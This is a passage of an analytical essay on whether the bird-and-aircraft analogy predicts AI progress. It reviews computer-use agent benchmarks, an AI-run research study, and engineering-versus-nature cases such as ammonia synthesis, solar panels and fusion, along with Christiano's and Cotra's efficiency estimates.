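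The two columns together also tell us how badly Opus 5 failed at the jobs it didn't finish. Each finished job earns full credit, so in the higher run the unfinished ones must have earned:

(77.67 − 44.33) ÷ (100 − 44.33) ≈ 60% of the available credit

Work that is 60% complete is more useful in some jobs than in others. A person who takes over a video that is 60% edited can save several hours. But the accounts department will return an expense claim for the wrong amount, and someone then has to find and fix the mistake.

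In the June tests, agents failed because they lost track of conditions, overlooked messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked and skipped their final checks. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. No model in the breakdown by length completed any job that takes a person more than 163 minutes. GPT-5.5 looked for what Floridi would call prepared surroundings, and 78% of its effort went to code, files and programming interfaces instead of the visible screen. It did very well on jobs with structured interfaces and worse when a requirement appeared only on the screen.

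The jobs take place on 31 imitation websites that the researchers host and whose contents they control, and every job has an end state that they can score. Real offices are messier, with lost passwords and colleagues who disagree about what the job is, so these scores may overestimate how well agents would do at work.

Leading language models attempt almost any task on a computer, so "narrow" is the wrong word for them, but they often fail to finish. Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, has more than a thousand tasks from 55 subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The best pass rate that Snorkel AI lists for the exam's current version is 46.9%. On more specialised tests, the best results are 30.5% for insurance underwriting, 27.8% for manufacturing decisions and 15.8% for building financial models in spreadsheets. This weakness is nearly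 the opposite of the one that the comparison with aircraft would lead us to expect, since an airliner does only one thing but does it with near-perfect reliability.

### Research without an answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of machines outside prepared surroundings. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table has drifted from what a model was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing power for experiments.

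The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mostly through poor judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small, weak tests. The one studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They added caveats instead of rethinking the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol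 and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days for comparison, but the agents hurried through their exploration, so lack of time is a weak explanation for their shortcomings. Eleven collaborators answered a question beforehand about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Nine expected that they would, and were wrong. People who know the field well had underestimated the agents' engineering, and they could also be underestimating how soon the agents' judgement will improve.

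It had not caught up by November, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

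Nobody can check work of this kind quickly, so the objection about prepared surroundings overlaps with the argument from scarce data. People can work in unprepared places largely because they learn about them quickly. A new employee who has to use an undocumented expenses system asks a colleague, makes a mistake or two and can use it by the end of the week. When a company rewrites its procedures so that an agent can follow them, it is partly making up for the agent's inability to learn this way. A machine that learned faster on the job would need less preparation.

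*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt in which agents explored a piece of software before the real job, setting themselves exercises, checking the results and keeping notes. The models were not retrained. With the notes, the number of jobs fully completed rose from 31 to 35 of the 82 offline jobs in OSWorld 2.0 (37.80% to 42.68%). However, the agents knew the test job when they chose their exercises, an advantage a new employee seldom has.

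## Whether flight is a typical case of engineers rivalling nature

Even a complete account of birds and aircraft would describe only one invention. Nobody seems to have finished the wider survey Kokotajlo asked for, which would cover attempts to build things with an obvious counterpart in nature. Eight other cases are too few to replace that survey, but they show that engineers have a mixed record against nature and that the mechanism claim is better supported than the efficiency claim.

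A machine that surpasses nature without copying it supports the efficiency claim only if it also uses much more of some resource than its natural counterpart, but several famous machines use less.

### Wheels, ammonia and solar panels

No animal moves on wheels and axles. Bicycles allow an unusually direct comparison between wheels and legs, because the same muscles drive both. A person walking uses roughly 3 kilojoules per kilogram of body weight per kilometre, and the same person cycling on a good road uses between a third and a fifth as much. Transport efficiency is therefore about 0.3 kg·m/J on foot and between 1 and 1.7 kg·m/J on a bicycle.

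The advantage of wheels depends on the ground. A bicycle tyre on smooth tarmac meets a resistance of about 0.5% of the weight it carries, while a wheel in soft sand may meet 20%. Marc Raibert, who founded the robotics company Boston Dynamics, wrote in the 1980s that wheeled and tracked vehicles could reach only about half of the earth's land, whereas people and animals could go almost anywhere on foot. Wheels work best on ground that people have prepared, and the United States alone has more than six million kilometres of public road. This makes wheels an even better example than aircraft of Floridi's point about prepared surroundings.

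Some soil bacteria supply plants with usable nitrogen by turning nitrogen from the air into ammonia at ordinary temperature and pressure. Factories make ammonia by the Haber-Bosch process, which passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and 150 to 250 times atmospheric pressure. The German company BASF first ran the process on an industrial scale in 1913. The high temperature and pressure don't by themselves show that the factory uses energy less efficiently than the bacteria.

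The bacteria actually use a great deal. To turn one molecule of nitrogen into two of ammonia, their enzyme needs about 16 molecules of ATP, which carries energy around the cell, and eight electrons. By breaking down one molecule of glucose, a cell can get about 30 molecules of ATP or 24 electrons. Glucose holds 2,800 kilojoules per mole, and two moles of ammonia weigh 34 grams, so:

glucose per molecule of nitrogen: 16 ÷ 30 + 8 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.87

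energy per gram of ammonia: 0.87 × 2,800 kJ ÷ 34 g ≈ 72 kJ

That is 72 gigajoules per tonne, and real bacteria use more because they also have to grow and stay alive. A good modern factory uses about 30, including the natural gas that supplies its hydrogen. The first factories ran on coke and used over 100, so they may have been a little less efficient than bacteria. Fertiliser from this process now helps feed about half of humanity. The case strongly supports the mechanism claim but hardly supports the efficiency claim.

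Solar panels beat leaves by a wider margin. Commercial panels turn 20% to 24% of sunlight into electricity, while a typical crop stores about 1% over a season. This comparison slightly favours panels, because the crop has already stored its energy and electricity needs separate storage. But if engineers can turn electricity into chemical fuel at 40% efficiency, a rough estimate, panels would still store about 9% of the sunlight.

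Solar panels also make it harder to forecast from such comparisons. In 1954, Bell Labs demonstrated a silicon cell that converted about 6% of sunlight into electricity, already a larger share than crops convert. Panels supplied a negligible share of the world's electricity for another half-century because they cost too much. Someone who applied Kokotajlo's method for engines to solar power, with efficiency as the key variable, would have predicted the spread of solar power fifty years too early.

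### Insect-sized robots, hearts, silk and hands

Engineers have done much worse at building flyers as small as insects. In 2019 a Harvard team flew a robot with four flapping wings that weighed about a quarter of a gram and carried its own solar cells and electronics. It needed lamps about three times as bright as sunlight, and its flights lasted less than a second, partly because it soon drifted out of the beam. In 2025 an MIT team kept a robot weighing less than a gram hovering for about 1,000 seconds, but a wire supplied its power. A honeybee weighs about a tenth of a gram, forages a kilometre or more from the hive and returns with nectar.

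These engineers had good reasons to copy flapping. Ordinary electric motors and small propellers lose efficiency as they shrink, so an airliner's design doesn't suit a machine the size of a bee. Power supply is another problem because sugar holds nearly twenty times as much energy per kilogram as a good lithium battery. The argument from flight therefore depends partly on size. Someone who knew only about machines lighter than a gram would conclude that insects were far ahead and engineers ought to copy them.

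In 1982 surgeons in Utah gave Barney Clark the first artificial heart meant to be permanent, and he lived for 112 days. In 2025 an Australian man became the first person to leave hospital with a titanium heart called BiVACOR, which pumps blood with a single spinning disc. It kept him alive for just over 100 days, until surgeons replaced it with a donor's heart. Other models have supported some patients for more than three years, but a natural heart can work for eighty years.

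The heart needs only a few watts, which engineers can easily supply. It is much harder to pump blood for years without damaging the cells, causing clots or letting in infection along the power cable. A stronger motor solves none of these problems, just as an excellent engine did not keep Langley's Aerodrome from crashing.

Spider silk is better than Kevlar for some purposes and worse for others. Kevlar, a synthetic fibre that DuPont began selling in the 1970s, can bear about 3.6 gigapascals before it breaks, compared with about 1.1 for the silk that a garden spider uses for its safety line. But silk stretches much further, so it absorbs about 160 megajoules per cubic metre before breaking, compared with only about 50 for Kevlar. Silk is therefore better for stopping a flying insect, though Kevlar is better for a rope that mustn't stretch.

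Other engineers have copied the silk itself by putting spider genes into bacteria. A team at Washington University in St. Louis reported in 2018 that fibres made this way had a strength of about 1.0 gigapascal and a toughness of 114 megajoules per cubic metre, close to those of natural silk. Companies have struggled for decades to make such fibres cheaply and in bulk, while DuPont, which didn't copy spiders, has sold Kevlar for about fifty years. So although people usually count silk as a failure to match nature, it also gives the mechanism claim some support.

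Robotic hands do the same, and they are directly relevant to learning. In 2019 OpenAI taught a humanlike robotic hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out the solution, and a neural network learned only how to move the fingers, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The hand succeeded 60% of the time on cubes that needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest ones. A person would learn to turn the faces in a few minutes, but would start with years of experience handling other objects.

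In 2025, students at Purdue University built a machine that solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, when the fastest people needed about three seconds. The machine used motors instead of fingers to grip the centre of each face and spin it, and it can't do anything else that a hand does.

### Fusion, where the key variables have not been enough

A reader of Kokotajlo's essay offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample, with a new exchange between Longs and Shorty. Longs says that we know of sustained fusion only in stars, and that anything smaller will run into unknown difficulties. Shorty answers that temperature and pressure are the key variables, so a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds hot gas in place with magnets, should be enough. If the gas escapes control, Shorty says, engineers just need better magnets.

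Fusion does have a key variable, and physicists defined it better than anyone has defined one for AI. For the usual fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen called deuterium and tritium, the gas will roughly keep itself hot if:

density × temperature × confinement time ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

Confinement time measures how slowly the gas loses its heat, and the keV is a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, tokamaks raised the product of density, temperature and confinement time roughly ten-thousandfold. Japan's JT-60U reached about 1.5 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³, half of what was needed, and no tokamak had clearly surpassed it by 2025.

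Lasers have done better by another measure, the ratio of fusion energy released to laser energy delivered. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules from a fuel pellet using 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and in April 2025 it got about 8.6 from 2.1. But the lasers draw about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot. In 2024 the ITER Organization said it expected its large international tokamak in France to begin running on deuterium and tritium in 2039. As of 2025, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, aimed to start a smaller tokamak in 2027. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to a grid.

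Kokotajlo can fairly reply that fusion hasn't yet refuted Shorty, who predicted a machine within a few years of reaching the threshold, because tokamaks haven't reached it. But this depends on which threshold is chosen. If it is getting more fusion energy out than laser energy in, engineers passed it in 2022 and are still a long way from a power station.

Fusion is also an unusual case because the natural version, the sun, didn't evolve. Kokotajlo's explanation of why brains would be complex and efficient anyway therefore doesn't apply to it. The sun's core produces less than 300 watts per cubic metre, about as much as a compost heap, and the sun shines brightly because it is enormous. ITER is designed to produce 500 megawatts from about 840 cubic metres, some 2,000 times as much per cubic metre as the sun's core. Engineers have to beat nature by a huge margin to build a useful reactor, which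 wasn't true of flight and probably isn't true of AI.

### The eight cases side by side

| Natural system and machine | Measure | Did engineers copy the mechanism? | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs; bicycle on a road | Energy per kilometre: the bicycle uses a third to a fifth | No | Mechanism claim only |
| Soil bacteria; modern ammonia factory | Energy per tonne: at least 72 GJ; about 30 GJ | No | Mechanism claim only |
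| Crops; solar panels | Sunlight converted: about 1%; 20–24% | No | Mechanism claim only |
| Honeybee; insect-sized robot | Flight carrying its own power supply: many minutes; under a second | Yes | Critics of the analogy |
| Heart; total artificial heart | Working life: decades; months to a few years | In part | Critics of the analogy |
| Spider silk; Kevlar | Energy absorbed: 160 MJ/m³; 50 MJ/m³ | No | Mixed, since Kevlar is stronger |
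| Human hand; robotic hand | Hardest cubes, fingers only: routine; 20% success | Yes | Critics of the analogy |
| Sun; fusion reactor | Net power: continuous; none for the grid | No | Undecided, but leans towards the critics |

These cases support the mechanism claim fairly well. In the three clear successes, engineers used a different mechanism from nature's, and the two machines that copied nature most closely, the insect-sized robot and the robotic hand, still perform well below their natural counterparts.

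The efficiency claim has much weaker support. Bicycles, modern ammonia factories and solar panels all use their main resource more efficiently than their natural counterparts. Only the first ammonia factories may have succeeded while being less efficient than nature, and then only by a modest factor.

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 is a better precedent than any aircraft for the claim that a machine can surpass nature while being less efficient. It turned less than 1% of the heat in its coal into useful work, whereas muscle converts about a quarter of its energy, so the engine needed at least 25 times as much energy for the same work. It still replaced teams of horses in pumping water out of mines, because coal was almost free at the mouth of a coal mine. Adding it to the table would strengthen the claim's record, but people compiling such a table could disagree about whether it belongs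 there.

### Christiano's comparison

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, made the closest thing to a survey that anyone has used in forecasting AI. He compared human-made devices with their natural counterparts, mostly by asking how much energy or mass each needs for a given level of performance. His results, in round numbers, were:

| Device and natural counterpart | Measure | Device compared with nature |
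|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine; kidney | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart; heart | Energy used | 10–100 times worse |
| Solar panel; leaf | Efficiency | 10 times better |
| Solar panel; leaf | Payback period | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage; liver | Payback period | 100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip; brain | Computing per watt | 10–100 times worse |
| V100 computer chip; brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
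| Light sensor; eye | Performance for its power | 1,000–10,000 times worse |
| Locomotion | Energy used | 100 times worse |

Christiano concluded that human devices are typically 100 to 1,000 times less efficient than their natural counterparts, and that manufacturing adds another factor of 100 to 10,000. He found the gap surprisingly small and consistent.

The calculations are quick estimates. For dialysis, he took a machine that draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts. He guessed that kidneys use half a watt, since they make up about 0.5% of body mass. The ratio is about 340, which the table rounds up to 1,000. The working for energy storage gives a ratio of about 1,700, but the table lists 100, and there is no working for locomotion.

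The results are also less consistent than he thought. If we leave out payback and manufacture and take the middle of each range, the six remaining gaps average a factor of about 56, but they run from ten times better than nature to about 3,000 times worse. Because the gaps vary so much, their average is of little help in predicting the next case.

Ajeya Cotra used Christiano's comparison in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which she wrote for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She described its numbers as "very much in flux". As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, the report treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, so Cotra needed to know how much computing a machine with human abilities would do each second.

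Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) describes how Cotra estimated the computing power a machine would need to match the brain. The brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, though the estimate she relied on ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. A machine might need more or fewer, depending on whether engineers or evolution make better use of computing. To judge this, Cotra combined Christiano's table with a comparison of AI systems and animals whose brains do about as much computing. In that comparison, a program that played the game StarCraft was about as impressive as a honeybee, though Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be impressive at. Cotra settled on the assumption that a machine would need ten times as many operations as the brain, or 10¹⁶ a second.

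Four years later, in *Open Thread 422*, Scott Alexander passed on an objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten, partly by comparing devices such as artificial kidneys and solar panels with their natural counterparts. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of those devices have little to do with how good machine-learning algorithms were in 2020. He argued that the same method would have given nearly the same answer in 2000, when the algorithms were far worse, and would give it again in 2040. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

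The objection seems to me right about kidneys, and Christiano's own figures for computing strengthen it. He put the brain at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 20 watts and the V100, a chip from 2017, at 50 trillion on 300 watts, which made the brain 300 times as efficient before he made adjustments. By that measure, the ordinary processor of 2000 that he mentions was about two million times worse than the brain. The gap shrank several thousandfold in seventeen years, so it isn't a constant of engineering. It also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. The V100 is only three times worse than the brain at the bottom of Cotra's range for that speed, and 30,000 times worse at the top.

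A critic in an online discussion of the method asked for a theory of why the gap should be similar in different fields, and suggested one. Evolution and engineering are both searches for good designs. If both are still far from the best possible design, the difference between their results might depend mostly on how powerful each search is and very little on what is being designed. The theory would apply only to measures that both searches had been optimizing, and it would need testing at several dates. Engineers caught up much faster in computing than with kidneys, which counts against the theory's simplest form.

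*Moore's Law*, a page on a wiki about Alexander's blog, objects more broadly that cars don't contract leg muscles and that telescopes are too different from eyes to compare. On this view, there is no reason to expect an AI algorithm's efficiency to be close to the brain's. This objection is too strong for flight, where one formula covers both birds and airliners, but nobody has a similar formula for learning.

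Christiano's figures also give some idea of how unusual the gap in learning is. Qwen3 was trained on 360,000 times as many words as a child hears, while he thought devices in use were typically 100 to 1,000 times worse than nature. But pretraining happens once, more like manufacture, and he thought devices were between 10,000 and 10 million times worse once manufacture was included. A factor of 360,000 is ordinary by that standard. The comparison is loose because it sets words against energy, and because he mostly estimated the energy used in manufacture by dividing a device's price by the price of electricity, which treats spending on wages and research as spending on energy.

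### How the choice of cases and measures affects the result

People cite famous precedents, most of which are famous because they worked. Suppose engineers have tried to rival nature at 100 things and succeeded at 30. If people remember 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, they will remember 24 successes and 7 failures, and will think that engineers succeed 77% of the time instead of 30%. These numbers are invented, but people very likely do overestimate the success rate, since schoolbooks cover the Wright brothers and not the companies that failed to sell spider silk.

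Christiano noticed a related problem with organs. He left out the liver's chemical work because nobody understands it well enough to say what a replacement would have to do, and he worried that the same would tend to be true of the hardest things biology does. He also observed that a replacement organ 100 times less efficient than the original might be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in building one. Both effects remove hard cases from the list and make engineers look better than they are.

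The choice of measure can matter even more. A fire engine pumps several thousand litres a minute and a resting heart about five, so a writer who wanted a success story could say that engineers surpassed the heart long ago. But patients care about how long a pump works inside the body, and by that measure the heart is far better than artificial pumps.

For locomotion, the gap between engineering and nature also depends on which machine one picks. In Christiano's table, machines are 100 times worse than animals, but a bicycle is several times better than legs. Among walking machines, Honda's robot Asimo used about sixteen times as much energy as a person to move its weight a given distance, according to a 2005 estimate. A simple robot at Cornell University, which let its legs swing like pendulums, used about as much as a person.

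Estimates of energy payback periods also depend on the method. Christiano estimated that a solar panel takes about 4,000 days to recover the energy that went into it, compared with half a day for the fastest-growing water plants, a ratio of 8,000. He based the 4,000 days on the panel's price. Researchers who add up the energy directly usually find that a panel recovers it in about a year, which reduces the ratio to roughly 700.

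The date of the comparison also matters. John Lienhard's undated University of Houston radio essay, *The Airplane as a Bird*, cites a 1989 article and lists things that engineers had failed to copy from nature, including vehicles that move like animals and computers that think like people. Lienhard says that engineers hadn't yet mastered four-legged machines, but companies now sell four-legged robots that climb stairs, and computers that can hold a conversation are common. A list of failures includes everything that engineers haven't done yet, so it is biased in the opposite direction from a list of famous successes.

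Lienhard's examples also show that the same fact can support either side. He counts submarines, which don't swim like fish, as a failure to imitate nature, but a defender of the mechanism claim would count them as a success.

### What a fair sample would need

AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) is a plan for a survey of the kind Kokotajlo wanted. It lists 32 problems that evolution and engineers have both worked on, among them jumping, insulating against heat, detecting chemicals in the air, sticking to surfaces and being poisonous. For each problem the researchers would find the best natural and engineered solutions and ask five questions:

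- How long did engineers take to reach half of nature's performance, then match it, double it and so on?
- Did their progress change pace around the point where they caught up?
- How efficient, in energy or mass, was the first machine that matched nature?
- How much longer did engineers take to match nature's performance with a more efficient design?
- How similar was the first machine to match nature to the natural design?

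The page's questions about the first matching machine's efficiency and design are the ones that the efficiency and mechanism claims raise, respectively. But the page describes a project in progress and gives no results. The twelve entries in AI Impacts' index of finished comparisons are all flying animals and machines, so the survey cannot yet show whether flight is typical, as it was meant to.

The list would be a good start because it mixes easy problems with hard ones, and because the researchers drew it up before they had results. It would still need some protection against the biases that affect shorter lists. The researchers planned to collect the best solutions they could readily find, and successes are easier to find than failures. They would have to choose the measures in advance and look deliberately for abandoned projects. They would also have to decide how to treat unfinished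 ones. Leaving out fusion power, which is unfinished but hasn't failed, would make the average time to success look much too short.

Many of the 32 problems are also related, so they provide fewer than 32 independent pieces of evidence. A better engine helps with flying, hovering, travelling quickly and travelling long distances, and a better battery would help both insect-sized robots and artificial hearts. If engineers had beaten nature in six of eight independent cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for their true success rate would run from about 35% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use. With 24 successes in 32 independent cases, it would run from about 57% to 89%. But if the 32 related problems were equivalent to only eight independent ones, the larger survey would be little better than the smaller one.

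Even a high success rate would apply to AI only if building an intelligent machine resembles the typical problem on the list. For the efficiency claim, the survey should therefore also record whether engineers could make up for a poor design by buying more of something. Newcomen's customers could burn more coal, and BASF could burn more coke, but surgeons can't stop blood from clotting in an artificial heart by giving it more electricity. If wasteful machines succeeded mostly where engineers could buy more of what the machines needed, that pattern would be more informative about AI than any overall success rate, because only some kinds of training data are for sale.
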